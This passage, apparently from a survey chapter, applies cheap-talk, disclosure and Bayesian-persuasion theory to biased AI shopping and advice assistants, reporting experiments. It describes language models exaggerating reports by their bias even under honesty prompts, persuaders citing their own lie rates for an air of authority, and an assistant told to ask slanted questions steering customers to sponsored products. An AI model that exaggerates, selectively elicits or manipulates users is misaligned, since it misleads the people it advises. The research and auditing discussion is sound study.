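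The theory doesn't predict which words the sender will use. As Dean (2017) remarks in *Cheap Talk*, the sender could use the names of football teams, provided that both sides know what they stand for. A receiver who knows the sender's bias, b, and strategy isn't deceived, because her estimates are right on average, but the bias makes them less precise.

Sobel reports a result by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh showing that a biased adviser who knows several things at once can sometimes communicate more than the one-number model suggests. An assistant that wants the reader to spend more on both Roman history and sea stories may be unable to give her a credible figure for either. Under certain conditions, it can still credibly say which of the two deserves more of her money, because it gains nothing by reversing the ranking.

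### Human senders and receivers

In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003; published in a journal in 2006), Cai and Wang had students at the University of California, Los Angeles play a simplified sender-receiver game for money. A computer drew a number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it only to the sender, who sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most when the action matched the number, and the sender earned most when the action exceeded the number by a known amount, d. No two students were paired more than once.

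In the table, a correlation of 1 means the message tracked the number perfectly, or the action tracked the message perfectly. The predictions are for the most informative equilibrium.

| d | Number and message: predicted | Actual | Message and action: predicted | Actual | Receiver's points: predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 110 | 102 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 95 | 94 |
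| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 87 | 84 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 72 | 66 |

Messages became less informative as interests diverged, as Crawford and Sobel predicted. But except at the smallest difference, senders revealed more than the theory predicts, and receivers relied more on the messages. At d = 4, babbling is the only equilibrium, yet the messages still contained real information. Trusting them nevertheless lowered receivers' earnings. Receivers averaged 66 points, and would have averaged about 72 if they had ignored every message and always chosen 5. Senders earned 37 instead of the predicted 29.

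Cai and Wang explain this by differences in how far ahead people think. Some senders told the truth, and some receivers believed what they were told. At the next level, senders expected to be believed and announced the action they wanted, while receivers expected this exaggeration and subtracted d. Receivers who believed an exaggerated message lost out. About three quarters of the students fitted one of these types or a more sophisticated one.

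The students didn't learn to play the equilibrium, even in a session of 31 rounds at d = 4. *Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) reports similar over-communication among people in Taiwan. Over-communication may not last everywhere, since exaggeration grew over time in the two-sender experiment in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016).

### Language models as senders

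*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gave the sender's role to eight language models. Each prompt stated the bias, the payoffs and the value of x to six decimal places, and asked for a single message. The researchers used five biases and, for most combinations of model, bias and prompt, 200 values of x. They made 39,569 calls in total. The receiver was a statistical program that estimated x from each message. The researchers fitted it to other messages that the same language model had sent under the same conditions.

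The measure of information is 0 if the receiver can learn nothing about x from the messages and 1 if the receiver can always tell from them which twentieth of the range x is in. The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
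| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 1.8 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 2.8 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 3.9 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 4.5 |

The models mostly wrote x + b as a bare number instead of naming an interval. With no bias, they reported x exactly. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of x + b. That figure pools three versions of the prompt: a neutral one, one that told the model to maximise its own payoff, and one that stressed accuracy and honesty. The version made very little difference, so the models added the bias even when the prompt stressed honesty.

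An adviser can therefore reveal a lot without being honest. An assistant that habitually adds $12 would answer "$52" when the best sum is $40. A reader who knows about the habit can subtract $12 and recover the exact sum, but one who doesn't will overspend. The number alone is also ambiguous, since it could be a claim about x or a recommended action.

To test whether the models could play the equilibrium, the researchers told them in further prompts how many intervals it has. The four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, then named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages. The other four almost never did. The researchers also gave the models a number of intervals that no equilibrium can have, to see whether they were working out the intervals or just following instructions. Gemini 3.5 Flash still named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35%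 of its messages. GPT-5.5 did so in at most 2%, so its success with the correct number could reflect either calculation or following instructions. The models may also have seen the formula in training, since it is standard.

The senders would have done worse here by playing the equilibrium. The program learned each sender's habits and removed any constant exaggeration, so a sender with bias b that wrote x + b lost only b², or 0.014 when b was 0.12. It would have lost 0.050 by naming the equilibrium intervals. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore don't conclude that the models are honest, and say that the next experiment should use a setting where being vague benefits the sender.

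### An error in reading the messages

A parsing error nearly led the study to the opposite conclusion about what the models can do. The receiver program originally took the first number in each message and converted it to an estimate of x with a single linear formula. That worked while the messages were bare numbers. After the hint, the same model might write "Interval 7" in one message and an interval's endpoints, such as 0.51 and 0.74, in another. The program read these as 7 and 0.51 and treated them as values on the same scale.

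With a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the correct seven intervals to six decimal places in 80% of its messages, but the original program classified it as using only two intervals, with an information score of 0.17. The corrected program handles each type of message separately and gives a score of 0.54, close to the equilibrium's 0.53. A second mistake, in the penalty for counting additional intervals, had prevented the original program from finding more than two intervals in any data.

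The researchers caught the main error by checking directly in the text whether each message named a correct interval and whether x lay inside it. Anyone who uses another program to measure what an AI adviser's messages convey faces the same risk, because the results look the same whether the program failed to read the message or the adviser failed to communicate.

### If the reader takes the number at face value

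If the reader believes whatever figure the assistant gives, the shop's best strategy is to say x + b, as the models did, or $100 if x + b is higher. *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) shows that a reader can do better when certain to believe the sender than when certain to be wary. At a bias of 0.12, the believer's expected loss is about 0.013, compared with 0.035 for the wary reader in the two-interval equilibrium. The believer overspends by up to $12 every time, but the wary reader is told only "a little" or "a lot" and often misses by more.

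This advantage holds only when the bias is small. If the bias is above about 0.33, the believer would do better to ignore the assistant and spend $50. She would do slightly better still if she could commit to following its figure up to a ceiling of $88, a solution that Ottaviani and Squintani credit to Bengt Holmström.

The result changes when credulous and wary readers use the same assistant. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, study a sender that addresses many receivers and cares about their average response, much as a shop cares about total sales. A share α (alpha) of the receivers believe the message literally. The rest know the sender's strategy and work back to x. In equilibrium the sender reports

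message = x + b / α

The credulous readers spend that amount and the wary ones spend x, so the average is

α × (x + b / α) + (1 − α) × x = x + b

which is exactly what the sender wants. If half the readers are credulous, the assistant exaggerates by $24. If a quarter are, it exaggerates by $48, because fewer people have to make up for all the customers who aren't fooled. Wary readers lose nothing, and credulous ones lose more as the people around them grow wiser.

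This equilibrium requires that x have no upper limit, since otherwise the sender runs out of larger numbers. Ottaviani and Squintani consider a limited range and a single receiver, who is credulous with probability α. The sender then exaggerates by the same b / α when x is low and sends roughly the highest message when x is high. With b = 0.12 and an even chance of credulity, the messages reveal every x up to about 0.71 to a wary reader. Their formulas give these expected losses:

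| Chance that the reader is credulous | Loss if she is credulous | Loss if she is wary |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.035 |
| 50% | 0.049 | 0.002 |
| 100% | 0.013 | – |

Credulous readers greatly help wary ones because they limit how much the shop can exaggerate. If it exaggerated too much, a credulous reader would spend more than even the shop wants, so its messages stay informative. Ottaviani and Squintani find that their model broadly fits Cai and Wang's data. When interests were far apart, senders chose the highest message 57% of the time, and high messages were less informative than low ones.

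Warning people about biased advice can hurt those who don't hear the warning. As the share of credulous readers falls, the adviser exaggerates more, and its messages reveal the truth over a smaller range of cases, so wary readers lose too. Reducing the bias avoids this. Kartik and colleagues discuss banks that both advise investors and sell services to the companies they rate. If every investor were wary, a bank would have reason to separate the two businesses on its own, because its bias would only make its advice less useful. With credulous investors, the bank profits from the bias, so there is a case for requiring the separation by law. The same reasoning applies to a company that sells advertising and also writes the answers its users rely on.

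A penalty for lying can also restrain the sender. In the model by Kartik and colleagues, the penalty is k times the squared gap between the message and x. When every receiver is wary and x has no upper limit, in one equilibrium the sender exaggerates by less than b / k but still reveals x completely. With a bias of b = 0.12 and k = 4, the exaggeration would be less than $3.

There seems to be no published experiment in which an AI sender and human receivers play Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk game, which would test how readily people believe a biased AI adviser. In a related experiment, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed what they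 decided. But how much to give depends on the donor's values, whereas in the cheap-talk game the adviser knows a fact that the receiver needs.

The students in Cai and Wang's experiment trusted their senders too much, even though the screen showed them the exact conflict of interest. People who don't know about an adviser's bias may well be even more credulous.

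## Persuasion by choosing which evidence to show

Crawford and Sobel's adviser can say anything, because the receiver has no way to check it. An agent often has evidence that the reader can check, such as a sample chapter, a page count or an independent report on the condition of a second-hand book. It can't fake this evidence, but it can choose what to show her and sometimes also what anyone finds out in the first place.

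### Unravelling with five grades

Suppose the second-hand dealer now has an AI agent to sell his books. An independent grader has given every book a condition grade from 1 to 5, and the five grades are equally common. A copy is worth $10 per grade point to the reader, and she pays whatever she expects it to be worth. The agent can show her the grading certificate or keep quiet about it.

If it always kept quiet, she would pay the average, $30. But then the agent would do better to show the certificate for a grade 4 or 5 book. Once she realises this, a missing certificate tells her that the grade is 3 or lower, so she pays only $20 without one, and the agent gains by showing grade 3 as well. The reasoning continues until only the worst grade is left:

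| Grades without a certificate on show | What the reader pays for such a book | Grades the agent would now rather show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | $30 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | $20 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | $15 | 2 |
| 1 | $10 | none |

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) make essentially the same argument, which economists call unravelling. In Milgrom's version, a salesman knows several facts about a product and earns more the more his customer buys. He can state each fact exactly, vaguely or not at all, but he can't lie, either because the customer can test the product or because the law forbids it. The customer assumes the worst about anything he leaves out, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so in equilibrium he hides nothing that matters to her decision.

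The general proof relies on the salesman always being able to reveal all the facts. His report therefore never leaves the customer with a lower estimate than the full facts would. A customer who understands his strategy makes estimates that are right on average. Since they are also never too low, they can't be too high either.

In the cheap-talk model, a larger bias made advice vaguer. In Milgrom's model, the salesman wants to sell as much as he can, whatever the quality, but checkable evidence still lets the customer learn everything relevant, which talk alone could not do. Milgrom has to rule out an equilibrium in which the customer ignores even precise evidence, so he requires her to act in her own interest whatever report she receives.

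### What stops the unravelling

Suppose showing a certificate costs the dealer $12. If the agent again starts by showing no certificates, it gains by showing one for a grade 5 book, which earns $38 after the cost. Buyers then take a missing certificate to mean grades 1 to 4 and pay $25, so the agent also gains by showing the certificate for a grade 4 book, which earns $28. A grade 3 book would then earn $18 with its certificate and $20 without, so the unravelling stops. Books of grades 1 to 3 all sell for $20, and the buyer of a grade 1 book overpays by $10.

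Now suppose that certificates are free to show, but the grader has never seen half of the dealer's books, and the agent can't prove that a book is ungraded. The ungraded books are worth $30 on average. In equilibrium the agent shows grades 3 to 5 and hides 1 and 2 among the ungraded books, and the reader pays about $25.70 for any book without a certificate. She overpays for books graded 1 or 2, while a dealer whose book really is ungraded gets less than the $30 it is worth on average. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (2016) studies this kind of doubt about what the sender knows and finds that unravelling no longer works. Milgrom's result requires that the buyer can check even the seller's claim to have reported everything he knows. Doubt about what the sender knows seems especially likely with AI agents, because a user rarely knows what is in an assistant's database.

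In a second version of Milgrom's model, the customer has time to take in only some of the salesman's facts. He shows her the most favourable ones, and she infers that each of the others is no better than the worst he has shown. Similarly, when an assistant makes fifteen true points for a sponsored novel and none against it, a wary reader can correct for the selection if she knows roughly how many points it had to choose from. Suppose each reviewer is equally likely to like or dislike a novel. If the novel has only three reviews, all three will be favourable one time in eight, but if it has twenty, the assistant can almost always find three favourable ones. Three favourable reviews are therefore fairly good evidence when they are the only reviews, and almost worthless when the assistant picked them from twenty. Agents that can search thousands of reviews in a second make the second case more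 common.

Finally, the reader may take a missing certificate to mean nothing. She will then pay $30 for a book without one, and the agent can sell her a grade 1 book at three times its value. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of what senders left out unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and senders based how much they withheld on those beliefs. A customer who buys one mediocre novel and never learns what the assistant knew about it gets very little feedback that would make her warier.

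### Choosing what the reader will learn

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) study a sender who chooses in advance how much information to generate, rather than which known facts to pass on, as in the cases so far. Their example is a prosecutor who decides which tests to run and which witnesses to question, and must by law report the results in full. The judge knows what the prosecutor chose and why. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion narrowly as influencing behaviour by providing information to someone who reacts to it rationally, so the theory doesn't cover flattery or pressure.

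The prosecutor example also works for a bookshop, with the same numbers. Any given book suits a customer with probability 0.3. She gains 1 if she buys a book that suits her, loses 1 if she buys one that doesn't, and gets 0 if she buys nothing, so she buys when the probability that the book suits her is at least 0.5. The shop earns 1 from any sale. It commits to a rule for which books its assistant will recommend, and the customer knows the rule.

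Without advice, buying would be worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so she never buys. If the assistant recommends only suitable books, she buys 30% of the time and gains 0.3 on average. The shop can do better by adding unsuitable books until its recommendation is only just worth following. If it recommends every suitable book and a share r of the others, her posterior after a recommendation is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7r)

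which equals 0.5 when r = 3/7. Out of 100 books, the assistant then recommends all 30 that suit her and 30 of the 70 that don't. She buys 60% of the time, knowing that only 30% of books suit her and that the shop designed the rule to maximise sales. Half of her purchases are mistakes, so her average gain is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, the same as with no advice at all.

She is indifferent between buying and not buying a recommended book, and the model assumes that she buys. The result barely depends on this assumption. If the shop recommended 28 unsuitable books instead of 30, she would strictly prefer to buy, sales would be 58%, and she would gain only 0.02.

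More generally, if p is the prior probability that a book suits her, the largest share of unsuitable books that the shop can recommend is

r = (p × gain from a good purchase) / ((1 − p) × loss from a bad one)

or all of them if this comes to more than 1.

### Finding the shop's best rule

As in the earlier example with sponsored titles, the reader's posteriors must average to her prior. Here 60% of books leave her at 0.5 and 40% leave her at 0, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that Bayes' rule imposes no other limit. Any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior can be produced by some rule for what to show the reader, so the shop can think directly about how to split 0.3 into higher and lower beliefs.

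A graph of the shop's sales against the reader's belief shows the best split. Sales are 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from there on. If the shop splits her belief between two points on the graph, its average sales lie on the straight line joining them. A string stretched over the top of the graph would rise in a straight line from 0 at belief 0 to 1 at belief 0.5, then run flat. The string's height at the prior is the most the shop can achieve, which is 0.6 for a prior of 0.3. The string traces the "concave closure" of the graph, and the method is called concavification.

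The shop gains from giving information only when the string is above the graph at the reader's prior. If her prior were 0.6, she would buy without advice, the string would lie on the graph, and the shop would do best to tell her nothing. When the shop can gain, its best advice either raises her belief just enough for her to buy or lowers it as far as possible, since a firmer refusal does the shop no harm.

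Bringing the two sides' interests closer can then leave the reader with less information. Suppose she loses 0.4 instead of 1 from a bad purchase. Her expected payoff from buying without advice is now 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.02, so she would buy anyway and the shop no longer has a reason to inform her. With cheap talk, closer interests can instead leave her with more information.

A reader who could commit to a stricter standard would also do better. If the shop knew that she would buy only at a posterior of 0.75 or higher, it could recommend at most 10 unsuitable books alongside the 30 suitable ones, and she would gain 0.2 on average. People may find it hard to stick to such a standard because it means refusing purchases that look worthwhile, but a reader could build it into an agent that shops for her.

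The same bookshop gives very different results depending on what the assistant can do:

| What the assistant can do | Sales | Reader's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Make claims that she can't check | 0% | 0 |
| Prove whether a book suits her, or keep quiet | 30% | 0.3 |
| Follow any rule that the shop commits to | 60% | 0 |

The assistant would recommend every book, so the reader learns nothing from uncheckable claims and doesn't buy. In the middle row, she knows that the assistant has the proof and assumes the worst if it doesn't show it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication can earn the sender more than commitment does, so 60% is the most the assistant can sell to a reader who reasons correctly. It could sell more to a credulous reader, who might buy everything and lose 0.4 on average.

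### How much the receiver can gain

In the bookshop example, the reader gains nothing from the advice that is best for the shop. Yachbes and Tardos (June 2026) studied how general this result is in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*. In their model, an AI sender knows the answers to n yes-or-no questions, such as whether each of six novels suits the reader, and commits to a rule for what it will reveal. The receiver then guesses all the answers and scores a point for each correct guess. The sender scores a point for each guess of "yes", right or wrong.

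Let R₀ be the receiver's expected score from the prior alone. Yachbes and Tardos prove that when the sender uses a rule that is best for itself, the receiver's expected score is at most

(n + R₀) / 2

Such a rule can therefore remove at most half of the mistakes the receiver would have made alone. Guessing the likelier answer is right at least half the time, so R₀ is at least n/2, and the receiver's score can rise to at most 3/2 times R₀.

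One part of the proof is a trade-off between the two parties' scores. On any one question, their points add up to at most 2 if the true answer is "yes" and at most 1 if it is "no", so the more the sender scores, the less the receiver can score. The sender's score is also capped, because the sender can get the receiver to guess "yes" at most twice as often as "yes" is true, just as the bookshop could sell at most 60% when 30% of books were suitable. If the sender reached this cap on every question, the trade-off would leave the receiver with exactly R₀.

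With this trick, the sender can always get reasonably close to the ceiling. The sender draws a decoy, a second full set of answers, at random from the prior and shows the receiver both sets without revealing which is real. Each set is equally likely to be the true one, so the receiver is willing to guess "yes" wherever either set has a "yes". If the true answer is "yes" with probability p, the receiver guesses "yes" with probability 2p − p². With p = 0.3 that is 0.51, compared with a ceiling of 0.6. Over all the questions, the sender's shortfall is never more than half the number of mistakes the receiver would make alone. An optimal rule must do at least as well as the decoy, and each point the sender falls short by gives the receiver at most one point, which gives the bound.

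When the facts are independent, the receiver gains nothing. The sender can treat each question as a separate bookshop and reach the ceiling with a rule like the 3/7 one. This is harder when the facts are related, because a message that makes one novel look promising also affects what the receiver believes about the others. Yachbes and Tardos construct a case with six related facts in which the receiver's expected score rises from 3.1 to 3.9, a factor of about 1.26, so the best possible bound lies between that and 1.5. If the facts are nearly independent, the possible gain is correspondingly small.

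The result limits how much good a misaligned adviser can do but doesn't promise any, despite the word "guarantees" in the title. The only lower bound is R₀, which a receiver who knows the sender's rule can always get by ignoring the messages. The ratio also depends on how we measure the receiver's payoff. If we count correct guesses, even full honesty could at most double R₀. In the bookshop example, the reader's gain without advice was zero, so the ratio is undefined.

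### Can an AI commit itself?

All these results assume that the sender is bound to a rule that the receiver knows. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) make this assumption for AI in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, where each AI company commits to a rule for continuing any conversation and the user knows all the rules. They liken this commitment to fixing a model's weights and deploying it. Hasani Balyani and colleagues chose the cheap-talk model for their benchmark because they think language-model advisers speak after seeing the facts and can't bind themselves to a policy that outsiders can verify.

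The two papers are partly about different parties. Collina and colleagues mainly treat the company as the strategic player, and a company can decide before any conversation starts how its model will behave. Hasani Balyani and colleagues describe an adviser that is the model itself, in the middle of a conversation, with no way to commit itself. For a shop's customers, what matters is whether the shop has committed to how its model will behave and whether they know what that commitment is.

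Fixed weights are not enough for either, because the system prompt also shapes what the assistant recommends, and an operator can rewrite it overnight after seeing what sells. Even if nothing changes, a rule the reader doesn't know doesn't protect her. If she thinks the assistant recommends only suitable books when it recommends everything, she loses 0.4 on average, even when it follows its rule every time.

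The commitment model therefore fits when the operator can't quietly change the model, its instructions or its data, and when users can learn how it behaves. They might learn this from a long public record or from an auditor who runs thousands of test conversations, provided the assistant treats testers and customers alike. AI agents are easier to audit than human salesmen, because an auditor can put the same question to identical copies as often as necessary. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the human example of clinical trials, where researchers must register the design before they enrol anyone, and departing from it invalidates the study.

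Cheap talk fits better when a user has a single conversation with an assistant whose instructions are secret and can change. Most shopping conversations today seem closer to this case, although a shop's reputation may constrain it a little. The benchmark mixed cheap talk with commitment. Its receiver program had information about each model's habits, as commitment requires, but nobody had chosen those habits in advance to influence the program.

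A sender can also persuade without a binding promise. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that it may be free to hide a test's result, as long as the receiver knows which test it ran and can check whatever it reports. She will assume the worst about a hidden result, as with the book grades. So a shop that can't bind its assistant could still reach 60% with a crude test of taste that passes every suitable book and 3/7 of the others, provided that it learns nothing more and the reader is sure of this.

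A shop's commitment to a rule doesn't by itself benefit the reader. A shop that commits to honesty gives her 0.3, but a shop that can choose its rule commits to the one that gives her nothing. Requiring operators to publish their rules would protect people from misunderstanding those rules, but the advice would still be no more useful than the operator wanted.

### Language models that announce how often they lie

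In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) built persuaders that try to create commitment within the conversation by describing their own reliability. For example, a car seller might admit to an 80% chance of lying if the car is bad, and the buyer can use this figure to work out how much a recommendation is worth. In one scenario, a farmer thinks vertical farming has an 80% chance of succeeding, with a gain of 1 if it does and a loss of 5 if it doesn't. By the formula above, the persuader could recommend it in up to 80% of the cases where it would fail, and its recommendation would still be worth following.

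One version of the persuader spelled out the calculation, and another put the same reasoning in everyday language. He and colleagues compared them with a simple persuader and one that used rhetorical appeals. Five language models played the people to be persuaded, in 100 scenarios. These are the acceptance rates when DeepSeek-V3.1 was the persuader:

| Persuader's method | Probabilities and payoffs supplied | Models had to infer them |
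|---|---|---|
| Calculation spelled out | 98% | 87% |
| Same reasoning in everyday language | 83% | 96% |
| Rhetorical appeals | 56% | 86% |
| Simple persuasion | 58% | 84% |

The large gap in the middle column probably overstates the theory's value, because the simple persuader's prompt in that comparison barred it from adding any benefits of the proposal, which rules out most of what an ordinary persuader would say. In the right-hand column, the calculation barely beat the alternatives.

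A further test suggests that much of the calculation's effect comes from its appearance. He and colleagues replaced the calculation with one that contained errors, or with one in the same format that was irrelevant to the decision. Models that had been taught the theory accepted 80% of the time with the correct calculation, 56% with the incorrect one and 75% with the irrelevant one. For models that had not been taught it, the rates were 55%, 26% and 47%. Errors therefore reduced acceptance in both groups, but an irrelevant calculation worked nearly as well as a correct one, and with 100 scenarios per condition, the difference between those two could be due to chance. He and colleagues attribute most of the calculation's advantage to an air of authority.

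The method also doesn't solve the commitment problem. A persuader that might lie about a car might also lie about how often it lies, which He and colleagues acknowledge as an "infinite regress of skepticism". They reply that admitting to some dishonesty is more believable than claiming perfect honesty. People may react that way, but this gives a persuader a reason to make the admission whether or not it is accurate. The success rate also counted every acceptance, regardless of whether accepting was a good decision.

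There is little evidence about people. Twenty-five AI researchers compared messages in pairs and preferred those based on the theory 63% of the time, but they were judging messages rather than making decisions of their own. They favoured the everyday version, while language models acting as judges tended to prefer the explicit calculation. Even a small model can learn the technique. After training on successful examples, a model with 0.6 billion parameters raised its acceptance rate from 51% to 95% with the calculation spelled out and the payoffs supplied.

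### Steering by the choice of question

A shopping assistant can also influence what it learns about the customer. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) simulated an assistant that asks one question before a separate recommender chooses between two products. The recommender sees the products, the question and the answer, but doesn't know which product is sponsored. The simulated customer always answers truthfully.

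In one example, two pairs of headphones have equally good battery life, but one is much more comfortable and the other is much better on a third feature. The assistant asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more. A customer who cares mainly about the third feature, and slightly more about comfort than battery life, truthfully answers "comfort". The recommender then picks the comfortable pair, which is worth 0.525 to this customer, although the other is worth 0.760. A customer who cares mainly about comfort would give the same answer and get the right headphones, so a reader can't tell from the transcript whether the recommendation was good.

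Li compared three sets of instructions in 40 test cases. With a neutral question, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time. Telling the assistant that the platform would benefit from a sale, but that it should stay helpful, made no difference. Telling the assistant to ask about the sponsored product's strength and omit its rival's raised the figure to 70%. This last instruction left customers worse off by an average of 0.055, on a scale where the products in the example differ by about 0.25. Customers were worse off in 12 of the 40 cases and better off in none.

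This is close to Bayesian persuasion, since the assistant chooses what the recommender will find out and the answer is honest. The assistant doesn't know the customer's tastes when it picks the question, so its choice reveals nothing about them. A suspicious recommender therefore couldn't correct for the slant by thinking harder about the answer, as the buyer of an ungraded book can, and would have to ask a different question. When Li added a neutral second question wherever the first answer left too much uncertainty, the loss almost disappeared, though asking the neutral question at the start worked just as well.

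The harm appeared only when Li explicitly told the assistant to leave something out, and the customers' tastes and payoffs were invented, so the simulation doesn't show how often real assistants do this or how much it harms real people. It provides better evidence about auditing. A language-model judge reviewed 20 of the slanted conversations and rated every recommendation consistent with the customer's answer, including five that were clearly worse for the customer than the alternative. The same judge flagged the slant in all 20 when asked whether the assistant's question covered the main trade-off between the products.

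## Several AI advisers with different biases

A bookshop that can commit its AI assistant to any rule for advising a reader will pick one that leaves her no better off than she would be without advice. She might do better by also asking a rival shop's assistant, because each shop then has to take into account what the other's assistant will tell her.

### When competition reduces information

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, showed that competition between senders can either raise or lower the amount of information a receiver gets. In one of their examples, two companies each sell a drug. Each drug has a 20% chance of being high quality for any given consumer, independently of the other. Half the consumers always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy it only if it is more likely than not to be high quality. Each company can reveal its own drug's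 quality for every consumer, or reveal nothing. The table gives the share of all consumers who buy from each company, with company 1 first:

| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 reveals nothing | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Both companies would sell more if both revealed the quality of their drugs. But each sells more by revealing nothing, whatever its rival does, because most consumers who learn its drug's quality find that it is low for them, and some then buy the rival's drug. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a merged company would tell consumers more than the two competitors do.

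Gentzkow and Kamenica identify exactly when competing senders can't reveal less than colluding ones. Each sender must be able to add, on its own, any further information the senders could provide together, whatever the others reveal. If colluding senders would reveal more than competing ones, at least one sender would gain from the extra information and could supply it alone. The condition fails in the example because neither company can test the other's drug. It would hold if each could commission trials of both drugs. The result covers only equilibria in which senders don't randomise, and it compares competition only with collusion, which may itself reveal very little.

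AI advisers that can all read the same medical literature come close to meeting this condition, while a shop assistant that knows only its own stock does not. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that additional senders can leave a receiver worse off when disclosure is costly, because each sender discloses less if it expects others to disclose more. In the laboratory test reported in *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (2021), a second sender increased both the information revealed and the receivers' earnings, but senders still fell short of the full revelation that theory predicted.

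### Biases that cancel out

Collina and colleagues ask when several misaligned advisers can serve a user as well as one perfectly aligned adviser. Their condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' utilities lies close to the user's own. If u is the user's utility and U₁ to U_k are the advisers', all on a scale from 0 to 1, then for every action and every state of the world

| w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + w_kU_k + c − u | ≤ ε

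The weights w are nonnegative and add up to 1, c is any constant, and ε (epsilon) is the largest remaining error. No single adviser has to be close to the user.

Their main example is a doctor who consults AI advisers sponsored by drug companies. Suppose drug A is best for 60% of patients and drug B for 40%. Only the advisers can tell which drug a patient needs. The doctor's utility is 0.7 when she prescribes the right drug and 0.3 when she doesn't. The A adviser shares her utility but gains 0.3 when she prescribes A and loses 0.3 when she prescribes B. The B adviser has the reverse bias. Each adviser prefers its sponsor's drug for every patient, yet the average of their utilities is exactly the doctor's, so ε is zero.

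Neither adviser alone would help the doctor. Without advice, she would prescribe A to everyone and be right 60% of the time. This suits the A adviser, so that adviser would reveal nothing. Out of every 100 patients, the B adviser would recommend B for the 40 who need it and for 40 of the 60 who don't, much as the bookshop's assistant recommended unsuitable books. The doctor would still be right 60% of the time.

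| What the doctor prescribes | A adviser | B adviser | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Whatever the B adviser recommends | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| The right drug for every patient | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

When she consults both advisers, neither of the first two rows can be an equilibrium. If she prescribed A to everyone, the B adviser could raise its payoff from 0.24 to 0.64 by telling her the truth about every patient. If she followed the B adviser's slanted rule, the A adviser could raise its payoff from 0.36 to 0.76 in the same way. The same reasoning rules out any outcome that gives her less than 0.70, her payoff when she knows the truth. Her payoff is the average of the advisers' payoffs, so in any such outcome at least one adviser gets less than it would under the truth, and that adviser can reveal the truth whatever the other does.

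Hearing both advisers helps the doctor only because each company anticipates the other. If each company designed its adviser as though the doctor had no other, the A adviser would reveal nothing, the B adviser would use its slanted rule, and a doctor who listened to both would still be right only 60% of the time. Collina and colleagues prove this point with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer who ignore each other.

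Now suppose the maker of A sponsors both advisers. Every weighted average of two identical utilities is that same utility, so the bias towards A remains and ε is 0.3. The guarantee from Collina and colleagues is that the user gets at least what an aligned adviser would give her minus 2ε. Here that is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, far below the 0.54 she gets with no advice. In one equilibrium, both advisers stay silent and she prescribes A to everyone. Neither adviser has a reason to change, and adding ten more with the same sponsor wouldn't help. In another equilibrium, both tell her everything, since neither can hide anything by going silent alone, but both would prefer the silent equilibrium.

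The biases may also fail to cancel when the sponsors are rivals. If some patients need an old drug that no sponsor makes, and every adviser loses when the doctor prescribes it, no way of weighting the advice removes the advisers' shared bias against it.

### Three kinds of user

Collina and colleagues prove three versions of this result for any number of advisers. All three assume that the companies commit to their conversation rules simultaneously and that the advisers all have the same information. In each version, the guarantee holds in every equilibrium among the companies.

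**A fully rational user** knows the rules, questions every adviser and draws the correct conclusions. If one aligned adviser could lead her to the best action given everything she and the advisers know, then several misaligned advisers leave her at most 2ε worse off than that aligned adviser would. The proof is the same as for the two drugs, except that it twice replaces the advisers' weighted payoffs with the user's utility, and each replacement can be off by up to ε. The assumption about the aligned adviser ensures that she acts the same way whichever adviser tells her the truth. If an adviser could tell her only part of it, her decision might depend on what the other advisers added, and the advisers' gains would no longer average out as the proof requires.

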